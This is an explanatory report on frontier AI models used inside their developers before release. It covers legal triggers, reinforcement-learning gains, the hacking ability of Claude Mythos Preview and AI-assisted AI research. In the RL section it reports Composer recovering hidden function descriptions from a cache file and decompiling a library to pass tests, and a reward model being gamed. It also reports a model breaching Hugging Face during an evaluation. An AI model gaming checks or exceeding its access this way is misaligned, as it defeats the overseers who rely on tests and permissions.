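# Capability gains inside AI companies before release rules apply

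## What internal deployment is and when a developer's duties begin

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use their new models in-house before they offer them to anyone else. Employees use them to write software, analyse experiments and help build later models. This can go on for weeks or months, and some models never leave the company. Lawmakers have mostly focused on the point when a model reaches customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the European Union's AI Act, laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Congress. They found that all four have gaps that could let a model used only internally escape the oversight legislators intended. How much these gaps matter depends on how far a model can change, and what a company can do with it, before release.

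### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a convenient case because the company disclosed a good deal about the months before the announcement. Most of what outsiders know about that period comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A system card is a developer's report on how it trained and tested a model.

Pretraining came first. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. At first the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make its predictions a little better. Anthropic used text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. A model fresh from pretraining can continue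 almost any text but makes a poor assistant, since it may respond to a question with more questions.

Everything after that is post-training. The developer trains the model further on examples of the behaviour it wants and with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model tries tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview substantial post-training, aiming for an assistant that behaves as the company's published "constitution" describes.

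During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint or snapshot, and each copy is a complete model that someone could run. "Claude Mythos Preview" is the name of a series of these snapshots. Anthropic also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it used to measure the most the model could do. Some of Anthropic's tests were slow, such as trials of whether the model could help people plan a biological weapon, so it ran those on an earlier checkpoint and relied on automated scores to show that the finished model had comparable abilities.

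Developers test checkpoints during training for capability and for alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic had let staff use a checkpoint as soon as the tests it ran during training looked good enough. With Mythos Preview, it added a step. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version away from its in-house coding agents, which can run commands on company computers, and let only a small group work with it while several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Anthropic called this a coarse check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its model GPT-6 Astra reports a similar requirement that a model pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

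On February 24, six weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic opened an early version to widespread use by its staff. Employees gave the model real work while Anthropic continued training it, changing its training methods at several points because internal use had revealed misbehaviour. The model that outside partners received in April therefore differed from the one employees had started with. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes an in-house period of weeks or months as normal at leading companies.

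Some of the work employees give to models is AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, gives internal examples, including translating the prompts of a safety evaluation and hardening an evaluation pipeline in response to a single prompt. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of Astra, which it described as a first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Such internal use contributes to the next model whether or not the company releases the current one.

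A release makes a model available to people outside the developer, whether through a product, a programming interface or downloadable weights. Some releases reach only a few outsiders. Anthropic decided against making Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its hacking ability, and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Meta's framework for advanced AI sets out five degrees of availability: internal deployment, limited deployment, controlled deployment, closed release and open release.

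A company's models, safeguards and risk estimates can keep changing after a release. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same weights. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Within two days, Anthropic had changed how one of Fable's safeguards behaved. With version 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents discovered in the meantime. Training of the next version may also be well under way by the time of a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large RL run for future versions of Astra on August 28, six days before it released Astra.

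### Where testing ends and internal deployment begins

The most widely used definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The report defines internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". This definition applies regardless of what staff do with the system, how long they keep it, or whether the developer later releases it.

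Read literally, the definition also covers an engineer who opens a half-trained checkpoint to see whether it works, which seems too broad. Kwon and Casper describe a system in internal deployment as functioning, performing tasks and generating value for the company, whereas a system in development is not yet operational. Internal deployment therefore means making a model available for use only within the company that developed it, for purposes beyond testing the model itself. This distinction matters legally in Europe. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, and Apollo Research reads this exclusion as covering only the time before any deployment, whether internal or external.

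In practice, it is hard to separate testing a model from using it. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6. Late in training, the company deployed several snapshots of the model for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with a growing number of staff using them. When an engineer asks such a snapshot to fix a real bug, the request is both use and test, because the engineer gets a fix and Anthropic gets evidence about the snapshot. Such use may also be the best test available, since Anthropic's 24-hour check on the later Mythos Preview missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) survey asked companies whether outside safety tests had come before "broad" internal deployment. The answers included before,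 partly before and after, and they depend heavily on what each company took "broad" to mean.

Definitions differ on whether a model is still internally deployed once a few outsiders have access. Anthropic shared early versions of Mythos Preview with some external pilot users. Under Apollo's definition, which uses the word "exclusively", internal deployment ended when the first of them logged in. The model then counted as released, because a release is access for anyone outside the company, though few people would say the public had it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank whose definition Pistillo also cites, still counts a model as internal if the company gives a few external experts access.

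Testing can also harm third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation and nobody was using them to get work done, so this was testing under the definition above, and a duty that begins with internal deployment would not have applied.

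Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think the word "exclusively" is the mistake. They would count any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes its AI research, its development or the infrastructure it runs on, even if customers can use the same model. They argue that outsiders have the same interest in how much autonomy the model gets and who checks its work, whether or not it is on sale. This seems right for deciding what companies should report, because a released model can still help build an unreleased one. Apollo's narrower definition is more useful for asking what happens before release rules apply, because a model on sale has already met whatever duties release brings.

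### What sets off a legal duty

Every duty needs a trigger, the event or measurement that makes it apply. Four kinds of trigger matter here, and each would have taken effect at a different time for Mythos Preview.

The most familiar trigger for a developer's duties is release. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, enforcement applies only when a developer releases a system externally, whatever its capabilities in-house. A duty that begins at release is release-keyed. For Mythos Preview, it would have begun on April 7, or when the first pilot user got access if that counts as release.

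A developer's duties could also begin at a threshold of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. For example, a law might require a developer to notify a regulator once a training run passes 10²⁶ operations. Developers plan their compute and can count it during training, so the duty could begin before anyone has used the model. However, compute is only a proxy for capability, and a poor one if post-training adds a lot of capability with comparatively little compute.

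A rule can also depend on measured capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists capability thresholds among the elements that company safety policies share. These are levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and call for new precautions. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. At that level, OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The policy is voluntary, but a legislature could write a duty in the same form. The duty would begin when someone ran the test, so a late or weak test would delay it. Duties based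 on compute or capability are model-keyed, meaning they apply because of the model's properties, whether or not it has been released.

Internal use can itself trigger a developer's duties. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review their risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper object that the law does not define "extensively". If such a duty had applied to Mythos Preview, the obvious start date would be February 24, unless the 24 hours of restricted testing before that already counted as extensive use.

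### The argument for earlier duties

The case against waiting for release took shape in early 2025. In January, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that centred on testing a model just before its public release. METR argued that such testing suits cars and toys, because their main risk falls on the buyer, but that a powerful model can endanger the public while still inside the company, through theft, misuse by staff, or the model's own pursuit of goals nobody intended. METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary, but it wanted developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well. Apollo's report followed in April, with the definition of internal deployment, a review of more than 20 legal texts, and a longer discussion of what happens if models automate the research that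 produces their successors. Apollo addressed its recommendations to companies, and METR's were mostly about what companies should do. Nine months after Apollo's report, Kwon and Casper focused on the legislation itself.

Drawn together, the argument has five steps, and each one needs something to be true.

1. A model's capability can rise after the last check tied to a release. This needs the training that follows a check to add real ability, either to the same model or to its successor. OpenAI's restart of an RL run for later versions of Astra, days before Astra came out, is evidence that training and release overlap. It is no evidence of how much the run added. A developer that repeated good checks on every new checkpoint would also take much of the force out of this step.

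2. The rise can be hard to predict. If developers could forecast what a model will be able to do from its training compute or from earlier models, they could put precautions in place ahead of time, and the date of the last check would matter much less. So there have to be capability surprises, in which a model turns out to have an ability that its developer did not expect, and they have to be big enough to change what precautions the model needs.

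3. A model in internal use can do harm, or can help to produce further gains. Either would be enough. For harm, the model must be able to reach something worth damaging, or be worth stealing or misusing, and the company's safeguards must fail. Stix and colleagues expect safeguards to be weaker and permissions wider in-house, but they admit that this is partly speculation, since companies disclose so little. For further gains, models must do enough of the research to speed it up, rather than merely taking over the easy parts while everything waits for experiments to finish.

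4. Duties that begin at release then come too late. The time in-house has to be long enough for the harm or the gains to happen. It was six weeks for Mythos Preview, and six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Stix and colleagues. It also has to be the case that nothing else is already doing the job, such as a company's own checks or a law that reaches internal use. Release duties may reach backwards a little as well: a company that expects to publish its test results in April has some reason to be careful in February. That reason disappears if it never intends to release the model.

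5. Duties should therefore attach to the model or to its internal use. Somebody could accept everything up to this point and still prefer tighter security or voluntary commitments. The conclusion needs a trigger that catches the dangerous cases without catching every experiment, and a regulator that can tell when the trigger has been met, which is difficult when, as Kwon and Casper point out, internal use gives off none of the signals that a product on the market does. It also needs the benefit to be worth the cost, including the cost of delaying safety research that depends on the newest models.

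## How reinforcement learning after pretraining adds capabilities

The argument for earlier duties starts with the claim that a model can keep gaining ability after its developer has checked it. Since late 2024, much of that gain has come from reinforcement learning (RL). RL trains a model on its own attempts rather than on existing text, so the model can become better at a task than the examples it learned from. This can happen during the weeks when staff are already using it.

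### How one step of training works

RL is easiest where a computer can check the result. Developers call a task and its files, tools and checker an environment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, dates the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, which learned from maths and coding problems with verifiable answers. Labs have since trained on a much wider range of tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a coding model released in 2026, describes one in which an AI agent takes a working program with a large set of tests and deletes one feature, leaving the rest intact. The model in training has to rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it has succeeded. Nobody has to write the task or grade the answer by hand, so a company can make a great many such tasks.

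The model attempts each task several times. A language model picks each next word at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so the attempts differ. The checker gives each attempt a score, the reward, which may be as simple as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training program then changes the weights by a rule known as the policy gradient:

θ ← θ + η · (1/N) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x; θ)

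Here x is the task, yᵢ is the model's i-th of N attempts at it, and θ is all the model's weights. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old weights. p(yᵢ | x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces attempt yᵢ when given x. ∇ marks a gradient, a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as that weight increases. The reward for attempt i is rᵢ, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. η is the learning rate, a small number that keeps each change small, and Σᵢ means a sum over all attempts.

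Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is weighted by +0.75 in the sum and each failing one by −0.25. The update makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. Nobody marks which line of reasoning helped. Habits that appear more often in the passing attempts become more common, including ones the developer never thought of.

If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, rᵢ − b is zero for each and the weights do not change. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves on some attempts but not others. Cursor had to select and create harder tasks during its run because Composer had begun to solve most of the problems it was given.

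Current variants keep the rule but change how far each attempt can move the weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses, also divides each attempt's score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in the example above a pass counts +1.73 and a fail −0.58. It limits an attempt's influence once the model's probability of producing it has changed a lot, and it adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

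Cursor's variant addresses a different weakness in long coding jobs. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a single score at the end gives little information about which of them were mistakes. Trying to use a tool that does not exist, for example, barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and looks at how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, without the hint, towards those changed probabilities for that turn only.

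For tasks whose answers a program cannot check, such as giving helpful advice, developers train a second model to predict which answers a judge would prefer and use its predictions as the reward. This is riskier, because the model in training can learn to raise its predicted score without giving better answers. DeepSeek saw the predicted scores rise while the model's results in programming contests fell, and it confined this kind of reward to the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage.

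### An early open experiment

*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper DeepSeek first released in January 2025, describes R1-Zero, a model the company trained to see what RL could do by itself. Training started from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, and skipped the usual stage in which a model copies worked examples. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning in a marked place, and it did not depend on how the model reasoned. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

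DeepSeek tested R1-Zero during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. The model's pass rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% before RL to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the rate to 86.7%. An early commentary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives the single-attempt rate after RL as 71.0%. On a separate set of maths problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easy levels reached its maximum early in the run.

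Leaked test questions do not easily explain R1-Zero's improvement, because the model it started from had the same pretraining and scored only 15.6%. DeepSeek also drew its RL questions only from competitions held before 2023 and removed pretraining texts that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, though it acknowledges that paraphrased questions could have remained.

The model also wrote much longer answers as training went on. Words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both maths scores and answer lengths jumped. Some of the capability RL adds appears only when the model has room to think at length, so a test that cuts answers short will understate the gain.

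R1-Zero's RL run took little computation by the standards of the field. It used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Pretraining V3 took about 2.66 million hours on the same type of chip, according to the company's technical report. RL added roughly 4% to the chip-hours and multiplied the AIME score by five. A regulator watching only training compute would hardly have noticed the difference between the two models.

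### How large RL's share has become

That 4% comes from the beginning of a trend. SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less total compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

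In 2026, Cursor attributed 85% of the total compute for its Composer 2.5 model to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. That is between five and six times the compute that went into Kimi K2.5. RL's share is at most 85%, since Cursor also continued pretraining on code and does not separate the two. Cursor is also unusual because it could build on another company's pretraining for free and use all its own compute for further training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a comparable share for their 2026 models.

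Controlled experiments give some idea of why RL's share of compute would grow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues fixed a total compute budget and looked for the best split between pretraining and RL. For a tiny model of 20 million weights, the best RL share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones, because further pretraining brought diminishing gains. With their larger models, however, more RL barely raised the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts and sometimes lowered it slightly, and more pretraining could be the better use of compute. The experiment supports the direction of the industry's shift toward RL, but it is not a reliable guide to the size of that shift at a scale tens of thousands of times larger.

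The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that RL can keep driving capability gains. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he argues that RL uses compute far less efficiently than pretraining. Cursor's difficulty with long attempts supports this, since a model may have to write a hundred thousand tokens to earn one score. Epoch AI replies that the data on how RL scales are thin, and that companies have probably made it considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. If Ord is right, gains from RL should slow as budgets run out, but they would still arrive after pretraining has ended, which is the period that matters here.

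These comparisons also depend on the unit. Training compute counts operations, but companies pay for chip-hours, and RL performs fewer operations per chip-hour because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining runs chips at 15–35% of their peak speed, and RL at no more than about 20%. RL's share of chip-hours or dollars is therefore larger than its share of operations.

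In a hypothetical example, a developer pretrains a model with 5×10²⁵ operations, then runs RL for 60 days at 10²⁴ operations a day, which adds 6×10²⁵. A rule applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total. Staff start using a checkpoint on day 20 of RL, when the total is 7×10²⁵. The total passes 10²⁶ on day 50, and the run ends at 1.1×10²⁶. The developer can identify day 50 from its own count of operations, but there is no launch, new customer or announcement that day, so outsiders know only if they are told. A rule that counted only pretraining would never apply to this model.

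In this example, if pretraining ran at 25% of peak speed and RL at 10%, RL would take three times as many chip-hours as pretraining but perform only a fifth more operations. The model may not learn anything important on the day that total operations cross the threshold.

### How skill spreads to tasks nobody trained

Developers train a model on tasks they can check, and then find that it has also improved at others. The broad explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every task, so a change that makes it better at checking its work on algebra can also make it check its work elsewhere, though it is less clear how far the benefit extends.

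Evidence from small open models shows that reinforcement learning after pretraining adds capabilities unevenly. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. For instance, Qwen's success rate on a planning puzzle called BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

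Cheng and colleagues explain this by splitting an answer into two steps, choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Maths training makes the language model favour certain strategies. In their mathematical model, these preferences carry over to a new task to the degree that it resembles the training tasks in the language model's internal representation. Performance improves if the favoured strategy suits the new task and gets worse if the task needs a strategy that training pushed out. Qwen's answers are consistent with this explanation. The average number of different strategies it used on a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, yet about one answer in eight followed a strategy that had not appeared in any of the 16 answers sampled before training.

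Some researchers hold that RL only sharpens abilities the pretrained model already has. If so, a developer could learn in advance whether RL might make a model capable of a dangerous task by having the pretrained model try it a thousand times and checking whether it ever succeeds. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles about programming a toy robot factory, written in a notation invented for the study so that no model could have seen it before. A small Qwen model failed every puzzle of one type in 128 attempts each, then solved all of them after RL. Cheng and colleagues would reply that the model may already have had the right strategy but used it too rarely for it to show up in 128 tries. For a safety tester, the difference matters little, because the model's failures before RL did not mean it would fail afterward.

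Sun and colleagues also tested how well models apply learned skills to new problems, using programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving container. Models trained on ordinary cases did well on harder versions with more collisions. They also combined skills they had practised separately, such as handling a rotating box and a rotating object, though less well as the combinations grew more complex. They mostly failed on cases that required a new idea, such as starting positions that make the ball repeat the same path forever.

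DeepSeek's finished R1 model shows a similar limit. Its rating in programming contests, a skill close to its RL tasks, was 2029, compared with 1134 for DeepSeek's earlier chat model V3. On a benchmark of real software repairs, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. DeepSeek attributed the small gain to having very little RL data from software engineering.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model skills that its developer doesn't want it to have. While rebuilding deleted features, Composer found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the description of a function it was supposed to reconstruct. In another case, it decompiled a third-party library to see how it worked. Training rewarded Composer for passing the tests by any method, including reverse engineering, which is a basic skill for breaking into software.

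### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

The best-documented case of an ability that arrived with general training is the hacking ability that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for hacking, and describe the ability as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This explanation makes sense because most of the work of either repairing or attacking a program is finding out why it fails.

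Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, flaws it had already found in the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete working attack by morning.

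Outsiders mostly confirm the leap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and found a large advance in writing exploits. Its evidence was weaker that the model had improved at finding flaws. The number of reported flaws rose sharply after Anthropic gave partners access, but so did spending on the search, and earlier models were already good at finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program that several AI scanners had already checked, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

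Anthropic says the model was "not explicitly trained" for these skills, but nobody outside the company can check that. The statement would also be true of a model that had practised on thousands of debugging tasks, some of them close to security work. Anthropic's explanation also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and RL, so the case is stronger evidence that dangerous skills can come with general ones than it is about RL in particular.

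Epoch AI compared outside benchmark results from an early internal checkpoint of the model with results from the version that partners received in April. The early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the April version was much stronger. Anthropic was still training the model while its staff used it, so some of the improvement may have come after in-house use began, though Epoch AI does not date the early checkpoint. An assessor who tested only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the hacking ability of the version that partners received.

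### Whether the gains are predictable

Calling a capability surprising implies that someone expected something else. The best evidence would be a dated forecast, made before training and compared with the later measurement. The public has weaker evidence for Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement from a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That statement described the model then on sale. Employees had been using an early Mythos Preview since February 24, so the statement does not show what the company expected of the new model.

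A trend line can substitute for the missing forecast. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to cyber scores since early 2025 and found that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A company that had planned by extrapolating the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's abilities towards the end of 2026 rather than in April. That is a capability surprise by the definition used here, but a company that had left a year's margin would have coped.

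There is a serious case that RL gains need not surprise anyone. Meta, for one, says that its RL delivers "smooth, predictable gains", as Fortune (2026) reported when the company released its model Muse Spark. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), supply a formula. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute C grows:

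R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before the gains begin, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches during the run. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between them, and B sets how steeply it rises. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 80% for A and 1 for B, the pass rate is 50% at C_mid, 60% at twice that compute and 68% at four times. If real runs follow this curve, a developer can stop a run early, fit the curve and predict the pass rate that further training would produce.

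Khatri and colleagues left out the earliest part of training, where the fit is unstable, and measured success on problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues did not limit their tests to such problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, to check the forecasts. The forecasts held up well for maths and for the average over all benchmarks, but were unreliable for coding and planning. Scores on single benchmarks also fluctuated more than the average. The shape of the curve was uncertain too. The logarithmic and S-curve formulas were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, but one run then kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicts.

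The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says of training in general that overall performance appears to improve steadily while individual capabilities can change abruptly, which makes hazardous capabilities hard to forecast. Suppose a benchmark covers 100 skills, and each goes from complete failure to complete mastery overnight, on a different night. The average score would rise by one point a night without showing which skill would come next.

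Sun and colleagues observed such a change on the robot-factory puzzles, where their model solved fewer than 1% of problems for about 450 steps and then rose quickly to nearly 100%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically. When a model trains on a mix of easy tasks and much harder ones, its score on the hard tasks stays near zero while training on the easy tasks builds up internal features that the hard tasks need. The score on the hard tasks then rises sharply.

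Sun and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial puzzle. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't work, so they first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. A frontier developer's training run mixes an enormous number of tasks, and those tasks may not all behave like this puzzle.

The best argument that capability gains are predictable is that graded tests reveal progress that pass-or-fail tests hide. In Anthropic's graded hacking test, a model attacks about a thousand open-source projects, and the worst damage it can do is graded on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, more than double, and took complete control of ten targets. The lower levels did show improvement, but a doubling of crashes is a poor guide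 to when a model will achieve complete control, or how often.

Researchers may eventually forecast capabilities better by looking inside the model, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that internal mechanisms can develop gradually even when behaviour changes suddenly. For now, the evidence supports forecasts of average scores on tasks like those in training, over perhaps a doubling of compute. It does not support forecasts of when a particular untrained skill, such as Mythos Preview's hacking ability, will appear. To know whether a checkpoint has passed a dangerous capability threshold, a developer has to test that checkpoint, and test again after more RL.

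## How using models for AI research speeds up their successors

Employees use a model to help build the next one while reinforcement learning (RL) is still improving it. This is another way for a company to gain capability before release rules apply. Unlike a training run, it has no fixed end, because each new model can help build the one after it.

### From one model to the next

The process starts when employees get access to a new model, which for Claude Mythos Preview happened six weeks before the announcement. Engineers give it the previous model's jobs, along with some that the previous model kept failing. It writes training code, builds tasks for RL, starts experiments and reports the results. Now and then this work produces a lasting improvement, such as a better way to filter pretraining text or a method that gets more learning out of each chip. Anthropic has sometimes called such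 improvements "compute multipliers", according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). For example, a method that reaches the same result with half the operations has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

The developer trains the next model with all the improvements it has collected, so collecting them faster lets it train that model sooner or make it better. Suppose a company used to need twelve months to collect one generation's worth of improvements and now needs eight. It can train the next model four months early, or it can wait the full year and train a model that is one and a half generations better. Either way, employees start the next cycle with a stronger assistant, and the company doesn't need to release any model to customers.

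If AI systems did all the work in the loop, the process would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Companies have not reached that point, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it does not know how to get there safely (Fortune, 2026). *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses the broader term "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up progress in building AI. Some observers think this automation could lead to a rapid rise in capabilities that people struggle to control, while others consider it a mundane extension of existing software tools.

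The disagreement is largely about whether models raise the pace of research once or whether each gain in capability raises it again. In a July note on the economics of recursive self-improvement, METR (2026) described the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in its model of the process.

### Which work models do and which work people keep

Coding has advanced the most. Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its shared codebase, Tom's Hardware reported. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in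 April 2026. The size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, so gains would probably be far smaller on production code that specialists have tuned for years.

Models also run experiments and maintain infrastructure. OpenAI says that its researchers now run more experiments, and that teams use agents to fix infrastructure problems that once needed a specialist. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, according to Fortune.

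People still set the research priorities at OpenAI and judge the results. Anthropic says its people also still choose which problems are worth working on, a skill often called research taste, and that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give a model that skill, The Decoder reported. METR found in the autumn that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

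Most of the work that has moved to models is easy to check. Code either passes its tests or fails them, and an experiment produces a number, but a choice between two research directions may take months to prove right or wrong. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimated how long easily checked software tasks could be before public models in March 2026 failed half of them. Its estimate was somewhere between a month and several years of work for a person, and much less if the model had to succeed nine times in ten. RL also depends on easy checking, so the skills that training improves most easily are the ones needed for the work that employees can most easily hand over.

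### Why a large gain in coding can be a small gain in research

A research project contains many kinds of work, and the slow parts set a limit on how much the fast parts can help. Let p be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by how long that work used to take, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds it up. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the part that has not changed, plus p/s for the part that has. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

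speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit how much the whole project can speed up. In a hypothetical ten-day project, a researcher spends four days writing code, four waiting for experiments to run, and two deciding what to try and interpreting the results. A model that makes coding eight times faster cuts the coding to half a day and the project to 6.5 days, a speedup of 1.54. Even if coding took no time, the project would take six days, a speedup of 1.67.

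The same formula gives these speedups for other cases:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (p) | 3 times faster | 8 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 4.71 | 10.00 |

Once a tool is fairly good, using it for more of the work helps more than improving it further. A tool that makes 40% of the work eight times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.54. Making that 40% instant raises the factor to 1.67, while using the original tool on 60% of the work raises it to 2.11. A company with an eightfold tool needs to use it on about 57% of the work to double its pace.

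The formula assumes that researchers carry out the same steps as before, one after another, but they don't have to. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments never used to happen because coding up a single idea took a day or two, and that people now try far more of them with AI help. A researcher can also start a second project while the first one waits for chips. The formula is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of how much a tool can help research that nobody has reorganised around it.

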